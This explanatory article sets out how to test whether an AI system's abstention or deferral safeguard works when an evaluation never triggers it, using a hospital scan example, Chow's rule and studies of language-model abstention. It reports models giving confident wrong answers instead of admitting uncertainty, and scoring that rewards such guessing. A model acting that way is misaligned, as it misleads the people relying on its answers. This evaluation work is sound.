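# How to evaluate an AI system's abstention or deferral mechanism when testing never triggers it

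## What abstention and deferral mechanisms do, and when a test leaves them unused

Many automated systems can decline to decide a case. A program that reads medical images may pass a doubtful scan to a radiologist, a lending model may send a borderline application to an analyst, and a language model may reply "I don't know". *Abstention* means giving no answer on a case because the system is too uncertain. *Deferral* is abstention in which the case goes to a named recipient, such as a person or another system. Research on abstention goes back to the 1950s, when Chow worked out at what point a program should reject a case instead of guessing. Researchers now call it the reject option, selective prediction, learning to defer or, where one model passes cases to a larger one, a cascade.

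People who deploy such systems count the mechanism as a safeguard, but an evaluation can finish without triggering it once. The resulting error rate measures only the system's answers and provides no evidence about its abstentions. A developer can still list the safeguard among the tested features. The value of such a result depends on why the mechanism was never triggered, which can happen in at least three quite different situations.

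### From the predictor to the fallback

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, divides such a system into a predictor, which produces an answer, and a rejector, which determines whether the system releases it. In the standard design, a further computation then gives the predictor's answer a *confidence score*, a number meant to track how likely the answer is to be right. The rejector compares this score with a *threshold* and releases the answer only if the score is high enough. Otherwise, the system withholds the answer and a *fallback* decides the case. The fallback can be a specialist, a larger model, or a default action such as stopping a self-driving car.

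Abstention and deferral mechanisms depend mostly on a confidence score. For a classifier, this can be the probability it assigns to its top answer. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, notes that this score needs no extra computation but tends to be too high on ambiguous or unrecognisable inputs, the ones the mechanism is meant to catch. Other scores average the outputs of several separately trained models, or of one model run repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that using a single threshold for all cases assumes the score is equally reliable across them. For example, a score of 0.92 may reflect a different chance of being correct on images from one scanner than on images from another.

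Some systems depart from this order. The rejector may run first, as a filter, so that the predictor never receives a rejected case. Or "abstain" may be one more output of a single model, with no separate score. For example, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained language models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. The design determines what a tester can find in the logs. A filter leaves no answer to inspect for the cases it rejects, and a model that outputs only "delegate" leaves neither an answer nor a score.

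### Coverage and selective risk in an invented example

Suppose that a hospital group runs a classifier on 100,000 scans a month. The classifier defers to a radiologist whenever its confidence score falls below 0.90. A wrong answer costs 10 units and a handover costs 1. For the moment, assume that the radiologist reads every deferred scan correctly. The scans fall into three bands:

| Confidence score | Scans a month | Share wrong if the classifier answers | Errors if the classifier answers |
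|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | 2,000 (2%) | 40% | 800 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 18,000 (18%) | 8% | 1,440 |
| Above 0.99 | 80,000 (80%) | 0.5% | 400 |

Two quantities describe how a system with such a mechanism performs:

coverage = cases the system answers itself ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers among the cases the system answers itself ÷ cases the system answers itself

The classifier answers 98,000 scans, so its coverage is 98%. It gets 1,440 + 400 = 1,840 of them wrong, so its selective risk is 1,840 ÷ 98,000, or about 1.9%. If it had answered every scan, it would have made 2,640 errors, an error rate of 2.6%.

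Neither coverage nor selective risk means much without the other, since a system can lower its selective risk by answering only the easiest cases. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) describes a memory-forensics detector that gave no decisive verdict on any of 43 memory snapshots, so its coverage was zero and its selective risk, the error rate on answered cases, was undefined. Even with every uncertainty gate switched off, 41 of the snapshots went to review because their underlying scores lay in the undecided band. When a test has no abstentions, coverage is 100% and selective risk equals the ordinary error rate.

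The hospital group ran a test of this kind. Before release, it tried the classifier on 1,000 scans, keeping only scans on which two experts agreed. This was a reasonable way to get clean labels, but it also happened to remove every scan with a score below 0.90. The classifier deferred on none of the scans and made 19 errors.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with uncertainty

A language model may be able to explain how to pick a lock but decline because of a policy on what it should help with. Much of the literature counts this as abstention too. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention as refusal to answer and gives three grounds for it: the query, the model's knowledge and human values. In its formal definition, each ground has a score and a threshold, and the system withholds its answer if any score is below its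 threshold.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, adopt the three grounds and illustrate each with a pair of near-identical prompts. Asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and specifying the 2006 film removes the ambiguity. For the second ground, they pair a question about the author of an invented novel, which is beyond the model's knowledge, with the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*, which is within it. For the third, they pair the lock-picking tutorial with a tutorial on planning the week's meals.

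Only the first two pairs concern uncertainty. From here on, declining on grounds of values is a *policy refusal* and does not count as abstention. The distinction matters because a chatbot that refuses fifty harmful requests during a test has abstained fifty times under the broad definition, but perhaps never because it was unsure. Some researchers already separate the two. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), for example, uses one set of test questions for ambiguous or unanswerable queries and another for harmful requests.

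### Chow's rule

When should a system hand a case over? Let p be the chance that its answer would be wrong, W the cost of a wrong answer and H the cost of a handover, and let a right answer cost nothing. Answering then costs p × W on average, and handing over costs H whatever happens. Handing over is cheaper when

p × W > H, that is, when p > H ÷ W.

This is Chow's rule: abstain when the chance of error exceeds the cost of handing over divided by the cost of a wrong answer. For the scans the ratio is 1 ÷ 10, so the classifier should defer when its chance of error exceeds 10%. If the confidence score equals the chance of being right, that means deferring below 0.90, which is where the threshold came from. The error rates in the bands support this threshold. In the lowest band, an answer costs 0.40 × 10 = 4 on average, compared with 1 for a handover. In the middle band, an answer costs 0.08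 × 10 = 0.8, slightly less than a handover, so the classifier should answer there even though it gets 8% of those scans wrong.

Under the rule, it can also be correct for a mechanism never to abstain. With two possible answers, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error, answering always has the lower expected penalty. For this reason, Hendrickx and colleagues require the penalty for abstaining to be lower than the expected penalty for random guessing.

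The same arithmetic has been applied to scoring language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a threshold t in the prompt and awarding 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for a mistake. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a mistake scores 10 points below a correct answer and an abstention scores 1 point below it, the same differences as in the scan example. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version (1 − t for a correct answer, minus t for a mistake, 0 for abstaining) and warns that the rule rewards a model for abstaining at the right point but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its own chance of success. This limitation applies to every version of the rule.

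*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found this gap between incentive and behaviour in open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On short factual questions, adding one line to the prompt made the models abstain more often but did not make them follow the stated threshold. A plausible abstention rate therefore does not establish that the threshold affects when a model abstains.

Chow's rule assumes that p is known, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn against applying it directly to confidence scores estimated from data. They prefer to fit the threshold to the system's measured rates of correct and false detections. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a score only needs to be on the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Scores can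 therefore be badly off on easy cases without doing harm. But a score of 0.93 on scans that the classifier gets wrong 40% of the time keeps the mechanism from acting where it should.

### Three kinds of occasion, and the label each one needs

To test the mechanism, a tester has to know which cases it should act on. An *occasion* is a case where abstaining or deferring would be the better action, whether or not the mechanism acts. A *trigger* is an instance of the mechanism acting. Occasions arise for three reasons, and the tester needs different information to recognise each kind.

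The case may have no determinable answer. A scan can be too blurred to show whether a lesion is there, and the bare question about *Casino Royale* has no single right answer. To label such a case, people who see the same material as the system judge that it does not settle the question. The labelling scheme must offer "not determinable" as a label, or annotators will have to guess. Disagreement between experts is a poor substitute for that label, because two radiologists may disagree either because the image is unreadable or because one has missed something that a biopsy would confirm.

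Sorting cases by cause can also mislead. Itai and colleagues class the question about the invented novel as a gap in the model's knowledge, but no model could name the author of a book that does not exist. For labelling, the question belongs with those that have no determinable answer, and a tester can label it without running the model.

An error rate can also miss cases where the system should have abstained but guessed correctly. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) tested its system on clinical notes and on control inputs that lacked the evidence needed for an answer. Its "unsafe-answer rate" excludes answers to the control inputs that happened to match the original note. The study separately reports coverage on the control inputs, which includes those lucky guesses. Both figures are legitimate, but only the coverage figure shows how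 often the system answered without the evidence it needed.

In other cases an answer exists, but this system would get it wrong. To check this, the tester needs the true answer and the system's *forced answer*, the one it would have given had it not abstained, recorded for evaluation only. Without the forced answer, the tester can't tell whether the system would have been wrong. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats withheld answers as missing data. It shows that performance on them can be estimated statistically only if the system abstains with some randomness, so that every sort of case has some chance of getting an answer. A fixed threshold gives the withheld cases no such chance, so the classifier could be arbitrarily bad on them without the answers it does give revealing it.

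When a system's output varies from run to run, one forced answer is weak evidence. Yang and colleagues drew five attempts at each problem and checked them against the reference solution. They counted an open-ended maths problem as within the model's reach if any attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three did, since guessing is easier there. Those cut-offs suit their purpose but would not suit the hospital, because a problem that the model solves once in five tries passes the maths criterion with a measured error rate of 80%. Five attempts are also too few to tell a 5% chance of error from a 15% one. Such labels also go out of date. Training changed which problems the models could solve, so Yang and colleagues drew new attempts from every trained model before judging its decisions.

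Finally, the fallback may do better than the system. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for a pair of models in which the first can pass a case to the second. It defers when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of the call. In the notation used above, with q as the fallback's chance of error and H as the price of the handover alone, the rule reads

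p − q > H ÷ W.

If q is the same for every case, this reduces to Chow's rule with a different fixed bar for p. A radiologist who misread one in five of the deferred scans would raise the bar from 10% to 30%. If q varies from case to case, the first model's confidence is no longer enough to decide which cases to defer. Jitkrittum and colleagues give the example of a specialist second model that is excellent on some inputs and close to guessing on the rest. Deferring when the first model has low confidence may then send the specialist the cases it handles worse.

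To label this kind of occasion, evaluators need the fallback's actual decision on the same case as well as the true answer and the system's forced answer. If answers are simply right or wrong, a case qualifies when the system is wrong and the fallback is right. If quality comes in degrees, a case can qualify even when the system's answer was passable, provided the fallback's was clearly better.

An input can justify abstention without justifying deferral. Jitkrittum and colleagues analyse several failures of confidence-based deferral, including cases where the labels are so noisy that both models are at chance. The system still runs the second model on these cases, even though its answer is no more likely to be right than the first model's. In the hospital, a system has good reason to withhold an answer on a scan that nobody can read, but referring the scan would waste a radiologist's time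 unless the radiologist can order a new one.

### Why the confidence score cannot serve as the label

A test is circular if it uses the system's own uncertainty scores, instead of separate labels, to decide which cases are occasions for the mechanism to act. Suppose an occasion is any case with a score below 0.90, and the mechanism acts on every case with a score below 0.90. The mechanism will then catch every occasion and never act without one, even if the scores are random numbers. Confident mistakes, which are the failures a tester most needs to find, are not counted as occasions.

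A model can delegate at nearly the right overall rate and still make many wrong decisions about individual problems. One model trained by Yang and colleagues chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems itself, and according to independent labels it was able to solve 81.8%. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to delegate were right, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. Evaluators could detect this only with labels that didn't come from the model's own judgement.

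Operators can also abuse abstention. Rabanser demonstrates that an operator can deliberately lower a model's confidence for chosen groups of users while its overall performance stays high, and so deny them service on the pretext of caution. If the confidence score defined when a model should abstain, each of those denials would count as justified.

### Three situations behind "never triggered"

When occasions are labelled independently, every case falls into one of four cells. The figures come from the scan example, first for a month of real use and then for the test of 1,000 scans. The radiologist is always right in this example, so a scan counts as an occasion if the classifier's forced answer is wrong.

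| | Trigger: the mechanism acts | No trigger: the system answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Occasion** | Justified deferral. Real use: 800. Test: 0 | Missed occasion. Real use: 1,840. Test: 19 |
| **No occasion** | Over-abstention, on a case the system would have answered correctly. Real use: 1,200. Test: 0 | Correct answer. Real use: 96,160. Test: 981 |

The mechanism behind the real-use figures works as designed, even though more deferrals were wasted than justified and most occasions were missed. The classifier has to act on the chance of error, because whether an answer is wrong becomes known only afterwards. At a 40% chance of error, deferring all 2,000 low-scoring scans is the better choice, even though 1,200 of them would have turned out fine. Deferring the other 98,000 to catch 1,840 errors would do far more harm than the errors themselves. Missed occasions therefore don't by themselves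 prove a fault. A tester has to ask whether they cluster in some group of cases where the chance of error is high enough to justify deferral.

A test in which the mechanism "was never triggered" may have contained no cases that called for abstention, leaving the top row empty. Staying idle was then the correct behavior, but a mechanism that someone had disconnected by accident would have produced the same result. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes such a gap in the test of a system that assigns reasons to resolved cases. The filter had removed every case labelled "not determinable", so the paper makes no quantitative claim for the abstention mechanism.

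The test may instead have contained occasions to abstain or defer, with the mechanism triggering on none of them. All the cases in the top row then fall in the right-hand cell. Unlike an empty top row, this result is evidence about the mechanism, and it may well be unfavourable.

The mechanism may also have acted, but the scoring lost the cases. A script that computes accuracy only over rows containing an answer will silently skip the deferred ones. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of abstention in models that take both images and text, could lose hedged replies in two ways. On one benchmark it drops from the denominator any reply that its automatic judge could not classify, and on multiple-choice questions it counts unreadable replies as non-abstentions. The coding method can even determine whether any triggers are recorded. For one model in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the share of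 abstentions was 20% under one method and 1% under another. Someone with the raw logs can usually recover the lost cases.

The scan test does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Judged by outcome, its 19 errors are missed occasions, so the top row is not quite empty. But they come from bands where the classifier errs on 8% and 0.5% of scans. Both rates are under the 10% bar, so answering was the right choice given what the score could show. The expert-agreement filter had removed every scan that belonged in the left-hand column. In real use that column holds 2,000 scans a month, and the classifier would get 800 of them wrong.

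## Finding out why the mechanism was never triggered

The hospital group's test would also have produced zero deferrals if an engineer had forgotten to connect the rejector, or if the classifier gave every scan a score of 0.97 regardless of quality. These faults need different repairs, so a tester has to find out which one caused the result. Five checks usually identify the cause, and none requires new labels.

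### Five checks

The tester can start by tracing every step between the raw cases and the final score, recording how many cases went into each step, how many came out and why the rest dropped out. The hospital group noted that two experts agreed on all 1,000 scans, but not how many scans they reviewed to find those 1,000 or what was wrong with the others. The trace should continue past the test set to the reported score, because a prompt that offers no way to abstain, or a script that skips rows without an answer, can also keep abstentions out of the results.

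The tester can next compare the trigger rate in the test with the rate in real use. The classifier defers on 2% of scans in a normal month, so 1,000 ordinary scans should produce about 20 deferrals. The probability that a random sample of that size produces none is 0.98 to the power of 1,000, or about 2 in a billion, which is too unlikely to put down to chance. With only 50 scans the probability would be 36%, so chance could easily explain the result. Before release, the tester can instead run the system on last month's unfiltered scans and count the deferrals, which requires no labels.

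The next step is to plot the confidence scores of the test cases and the unfiltered cases on the same axis and mark the threshold. If the unfiltered scores extend below the threshold and the test scores stop just above it, something removed the low-scoring cases from the test set. If neither group has scores below the threshold, the threshold may be out of range or the score may barely respond to difficulty. If some scores fall below the threshold and the system answered those cases anyway, the rejector isn't receiving the score or isn't acting on it.

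The fourth check is to read the nineteen errors among the answered cases, each with its score. This takes little time. The tester looks for cases that a careful person would have called doubtful, and for anything the errors have in common, such as the same scanner, clinic or type of question.

Last, the tester can raise the threshold on a copy of the system and run the test again. (Some rejectors compare an uncertainty score with a ceiling, in which case the tester lowers the ceiling.) About 184 of the 1,000 test scans have scores between 0.90 and 0.99, so the classifier should defer on those scans when the threshold is 0.99. If it still defers on none, the mechanism doesn't work. If it does defer, the tester can count the errors among the deferred scans. The classifier errs on 8% of scans in this band, so the 184 deferrals should include about 15 of the 19 errors. If the score were unrelated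 to correctness, they would include only three or four.

| Cause of the zero | Check that reveals it | What the tester finds |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions filtered out | Tracing the filters, then comparing trigger rates | A step removes unclear cases, and unfiltered cases do trigger the mechanism |
| Test format or scoring | Following a case from prompt to reported number | The system has no way to abstain, or the script drops or relabels abstentions |
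| Confidence score blind to the errors | Reading the errors with their scores | Wrong answers score about as high as right ones |
| Behaviour lost in training | Comparing trigger rates between model versions | An earlier version abstains on the same cases |
| Threshold out of reach or connection broken | Plotting the scores, then raising the threshold | Every score clears the threshold, or low scores have no effect |

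These causes can occur together. The expert-agreement filter is enough to explain why the mechanism never triggered in the hospital's test, but the rejector could also be disconnected and nobody would know. A tester who finds one cause should still run the remaining checks.

### Occasions filtered out before the test

Wu's evaluation, which dropped every "not determinable" case, has unusually clear records of its filtering. It started with 1,000 labelled instances, of which 991 had sources attached and 162 passed an eligibility filter. Wu used 129 of the 162 to estimate how common each reason was and evaluated the system on the remaining 33.

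Because the "not determinable" cases were filtered out, the measured precision applies only to cases where a reason can be determined, and Wu makes no claim about the abstention mechanism. The proposed remedy is to run the system on the unfiltered pool and count an abstention as a prediction of "not determinable". The pool already has those labels, so this should need little new annotation. It would also enlarge the sample, which would help because Wu warns that with 33 instances, a difference of 0.05 in the main score could be noise.

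A filter log should also record how many instances each step removed for each reason. If the log shows only that one step reduced 991 instances to 162, readers can't tell how many of the 829 were removed because they were undeterminable.

Screening for diabetic retinopathy provides an older and much larger example. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and screening programmes look for it in photographs of the eye. Some photographs are too poor to grade. A Google algorithm for this task produces a severity grade and also a separate score for whether the image is gradable, with a threshold on that score. In effect, it has an abstention mechanism. Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested the algorithm on archived photographs from Thailand's national screening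 programme, against the 13 regional graders who do this work there. These are their counts of gradable and ungradable images:

| | Algorithm: gradable | Algorithm: ungradable |
|---|---|---|
| **Regional grader: gradable** | 25,348 | 1,765 |
| **Regional grader: ungradable** | 1,239 | 1,591 |

The study excluded all images that either the algorithm or the grader called ungradable, which was 4,595 of 29,943 (15%). The algorithm had called 3,356 of these ungradable, or 11% of all images. The mechanism therefore triggered often, but the exclusion rule removed every such case from the test set. The rule also removed 1,239 images that only the grader called ungradable, where a tester would look for cases in which the algorithm should have abstained but didn't. The main analysis covers 25,326 images, 22 fewer than remain in the table after these exclusions. On those images, the algorithm found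 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the graders, but it had a slightly higher rate of false alarms. These figures apply only to images that both the algorithm and the grader considered gradable.

The study's supplement contains evidence about the abstentions. Retinal specialists reviewed 982 images on which the algorithm and the grader disagreed about gradability. They agreed with the algorithm on 547 of the 603 images that only the algorithm had declined, and with the grader on 224 of the 379 that only the grader had declined. The algorithm would therefore have graded 224 images that it should have declined. For macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that the algorithm assesses separately, the specialists considered 493 of the 689 disputed abstentions unnecessary. These numbers cover only disputed images, so they can't be read as rates for all abstentions.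 But they are the study's only test of the mechanism, and they suggest that the system abstained well on one question but far too readily on macular oedema.

Clinics could not exclude the poor photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. They found that the model's image-quality thresholds conflicted with the quality of images the clinics could produce under imperfect conditions and with limited resources. This problem does not show up in an accuracy figure calculated only on gradable images.

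The later prospective study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), kept ungradable images in the workflow and followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. An ungradable image was now a ground for referral, so each abstention could add a referral. Retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure. A total of 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images or poor eyesight. This figure counts patients and combines all four grounds, so it can't be compared with the 11% of images that the algorithm declined in the archive. The study still excluded patients if staff could not photograph either eye.

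### Formats and scores that leave no room for abstention

Most tests of language models award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. On a question with four options, a random guess scores a quarter of a point on average.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

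A test's scoring affects a model's behaviour through the developers, who compare versions of the model and keep the one with the better headline score. The model usually isn't told how its answers are scored, so it can't adjust to the scoring during the test. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The safeguard reduced both wrong answers and accuracy in all four models, because some of the withheld answers would have been right. A developer who selects on accuracy would reject it. Their 2025 preprint also reviewed the benchmarks on popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

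To check quickly whether the test can score abstentions, the tester can enter "I don't know" by hand for every case and run the scoring script. If the script returns zero, an error message or an empty table, the test has no way to score them. It also matters a great deal whether the prompt names abstaining as an option, which the section on scoring covers.

Sometimes the problem is the count of abstentions itself. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) audited GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in. They asked it 203 questions from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety benchmark, through both the chat website and the programming interface (API), with and without web search. They ran each question three times in each of these four setups. The 2,436 responses contained no abstentions.

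But the model had little opportunity to abstain. Most SafetyBench questions offer only "yes" and "no" as answers. The audit counted an abstention only if the model refused to pick any option, with a reply such as "I cannot help with this". Such a reply is closer to a policy refusal than to an admission of uncertainty. The model's accuracy ranged from 80.6% to 88.5% across the four conditions, so at least 11% of its answers were wrong in each. It also changed its answer between identical runs on 6.4% to 12.8% of the questions. Those are the questions to read first, although a changing answer doesn't prove that the model should have abstained.

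The same definition produced an odder result on BBQ, a benchmark about social bias. BBQ offers "can't be determined" as an option, and it is the correct choice for half of the question variants. The audit recorded that choice as an ordinary answer, and the only abstentions it recorded were six refusals in 2,376 responses. This makes sense for an audit of how consistently a chatbot refuses, but a study of uncertainty would need to count the "can't be determined" answers instead.

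In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) measured how the score of a system that can abstain changes when a test removes that option. The system compares two texts and outputs YES, NO or TBD ("to be determined"). TBD was the correct answer for 14,064 of the 44,597 test cases. With all three outputs, the system had a macro F1 of 0.8252, a score that combines precision and recall for each class and then averages across the three classes. When Chandrasekaran collapsed the same outputs into YES and NO, the score fell to 0.4945.

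Most of that drop follows directly from removing the TBD option. A system that can't output TBD scores 0 on the TBD class, where it had scored 0.7956, and this alone takes 0.265 off the average. The other 0.065 comes from TBD cases that are now classified as YES or NO, which lowers the precision of those classes. Without the third option, even a model that classified every YES and NO case perfectly could not have scored above about 0.56 on this test set. The 0.4945 therefore measures how badly a yes/no format fits a set in which almost a third of the cases are undecidable, and is not evidence that the model defers well. The drop was visible only because the TBD cases stayed in the test. If they had been removed along with the option, the score would not have shown that anything was missing.

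### Wrong and confident

A mechanism that relies on a confidence score can't catch an error that gets a high score. Chandrasekaran's system could output TBD, but it answered YES or NO in 2,872 of the 14,064 cases where TBD was correct, or about a fifth. Its mean confidence on the 1,729 YES answers was 0.74. In one case, the text called a man named Bauerstein clever, and the system had to decide whether this supported the statement that he was old. The correct output was TBD because the text doesn't mention his age, but the system answered NO with a probability of 0.715.

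Comparing trigger rates would not have revealed this. The system deferred on 14,070 cases, almost exactly as many as it should have, because 2,878 unnecessary deferrals offset 2,872 missed ones. The errors became visible only when Chandrasekaran sorted them by type and looked at their confidence. The confidence score was still of some use, since withholding the least confident tenth of the cases raised macro F1 on the rest to 0.863, but many of the errors remained.

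Confident errors can also go unnoticed if they are concentrated in a group too small to change the averages much. Suppose 500 of the 18,000 scans in the hospital's middle band come from a new scanner, and the classifier gets 200 of these wrong. That 40% error rate is far above the 10% at which it should defer. The other 17,500 scans in the band have 1,240 errors, about 7%. The band as a whole still has an 8% error rate, so a chart of error rate against score looks the same as before. In the test of 1,000 scans, the new scanner would contribute about five scans and two errors. Someone who reads the 19 errors and checks where each came from has a fair chance of noticing the link to the new scanner. Two errors prove little, but they are a good reason to pull more scans from that machine. A later section covers how to draw a sample that contains enough confident errors.

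With language models, testers can predict some of the places to look. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong expansion instead of saying that it didn't know. The paper proves, for a simplified setting, that a model that has had only its initial training on text will give false answers at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely be wrong about capital cities, which appear many times. A set of errors full of obscure dates and names fits this pattern. The two-answer safeguard described above doesn't solve the problem, because a model that makes the same mistake twice passes as consistent.

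Raising the threshold helps show whether the score is uninformative or the threshold was merely too low. If the newly deferred cases contain many more errors than the rest, the score is informative and the threshold was too low. Similarly, the Thai archive study found that the algorithm's specificity was much lower than the human graders' on images where its top score was below 0.7, so low scores did mark images on which a person would have produced fewer false positives. If the newly deferred cases contain no more errors than the rest, moving the threshold will only send more work to the fallback, and the system needs a better score.

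### Abstention lost in training

Some models learn when to abstain through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The reward for abstaining then has to lie between the reward for success and the reward for an error, and the exact value is hard to get right.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, showed this with a small neural network that moves through mazes. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal within 50 steps and nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time. It could also take a clear passage to a safe square for a fixed reward c. Every maze had a solution. With c at 0.1, a standard training method drove use of the safe square towards zero. With c at 0.2, the network still solved some mazes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value from 0.3 upwards,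 it ended up going to the safe square every time and solving no mazes.

An agent that reaches the goal with probability p earns p on average by trying and c by retreating. Early in training, p is small, so setting c to 0.4 makes retreating the better choice almost everywhere. The agent then stops trying, and without attempts it can't learn to solve mazes. When c is below p, trying earns more, and the agent gradually stops retreating.

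Once either habit is complete, it is hard to reverse. This kind of training works from differences in reward between attempts, and if nearly all attempts end the same way there are hardly any differences. Arora and colleagues prove that

size of the update ≤ G × (1 − share of attempts with the dominant outcome),

where G is a constant. If 99.9% of attempts end in retreat, the update is at most a thousandth of G. The bound holds equally for an agent that always guesses and always fails. A developer who finds that a model never abstains and simply raises the reward may therefore end up with a model that always does.

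The same thing happened with language models. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on maths problems with c at 0.4, came to abstain on every training problem. Arora and colleagues then changed the training objective so that the update does not vanish, and the same model solved 21% of the problems and abstained on 58%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found the ordinary approach less fragile, reporting that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on how often a model succeeds when training begins, as the maze results suggest. A tester therefore can't tell from the reward alone whether the behaviour survived.

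Training without a reward for stopping also affects agents that act over many steps. Arora and colleagues trained a language model to play Minesweeper on puzzles that took eight moves, then tested it with a budget of twelve. With no reward for stopping safely, the agent hit a mine in 17.0% of games, and its errors became more frequent late in the game, when gambling was the only way left to earn a reward. With the changed objective and a reward of 0.5 for avoiding mines without finishing, it hit a mine in 6.0% of games and won 77.4%, up from 67.4%.

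The agent with no reward for stopping still finished 15.6% of its games without winning or hitting a mine, which the scoring counts as a fallback. In some of these games, the agent may just have run out of turns. A tester who counts fallbacks should therefore read a few of the games before concluding that the agent chose to play safe.

To check whether training removed the behaviour, the tester can run the same cases through the version from before the training stage in question. If that version abstains and the new one doesn't, training is the likely cause. When no earlier version is available, the developer may be able to say how abstentions were rewarded during training. If they received the same reward as wrong answers, training gave the model no incentive to keep abstaining. A tester with access to the model's output probabilities can check more directly by measuring the probability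 of abstaining on each case. If it stays near zero on every case, including hopeless ones, that suggests the behaviour is gone. If it rises on hard cases but never gets high enough for the model to abstain, the behaviour is probably still there, and a different threshold could trigger it.

### A threshold out of reach or a broken connection

Some thresholds can never trigger the mechanism. A classifier that chooses between two answers and reports the probability of the likelier one can't report less than 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 has no effect. With four answers, the minimum is 0.25. Mismatched units cause the same problem. If one program reports confidence as a percentage and another expects a number between 0 and 1, 55% confidence is read as 55 and passes a threshold of 0.90. The plot of scores against the threshold shows both mistakes, because every case lies on the same side of the line.

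Changes in the inputs can also stop an abstention mechanism from triggering. In the rule behind Wu's results, each source that supports a reason adds a weight to it, and the system outputs the reason once its total reaches 1.0. A long source with a grounded explanation adds 1.0 and most weaker ones add 0.3, so one good source or four weak ones are enough. Sources that support other reasons don't lower the total. An instance can have up to 25 sources, and each additional source is another chance for a reason to reach 1.0.

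Wu works out the consequence for a simpler version in which all sources count equally. Suppose a reason applies in 20% of cases, and a source names it 90% of the time when it applies and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If two out of three sources name it, the probability that it applies is about 39%. If two out of six do, the probability is about 0.1%, because four sources didn't name it. A rule that counts votes treats the two cases alike, so on cases with many sources the system will give answers it should withhold. Wu derived this mathematically and has not tested it on the running system. To check a similar design, a tester can group the cases by number of sources and see whether abstentions disappear and precision falls as the number grows.

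The remaining possibility is that the score and the threshold are both fine but nothing connects them. For example, the service that computes the score might time out, and the software might fill in a default of 1.0. Or the test might call the model directly when the rejector is part of the product around it. Encarnación and colleagues point out that the ChatGPT website adds system prompts and moderation that the API lacks. In their audit, answers from the website and the API disagreed more often than repeated runs of either one did, so a test through one route is weak evidence about a safeguard on the other.

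To find a broken connection, the tester sets the threshold above the highest possible score, again on a copy of the system. The copy should now withhold every answer, and any answer it still gives has bypassed the mechanism. The tester then sets the threshold in the middle of the range and compares the number of scans that score below it with the number deferred. If 184 scans score below 0.99 and the classifier defers on only 150 of them, 34 scans got past the rejector, and the tester can look for the fault in their logs.

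## What a test without a single abstention shows

The hospital group's test does support one claim, that the classifier errs on about 1.9% of the scans it answers. It made 19 errors on 1,000 test scans, which, allowing for chance, is compatible with a true rate between about 1.2% and 3%, and its error rate in real use is also 1.9%. But the rate in real use stays at 1.9% only because the rejector holds back the 2,000 low-scoring scans each month, and the test never checked that it does. With the rejector disconnected, the rate in real use would be 2.6%, and the test result would have been the same.

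### What the mechanism is worth per case

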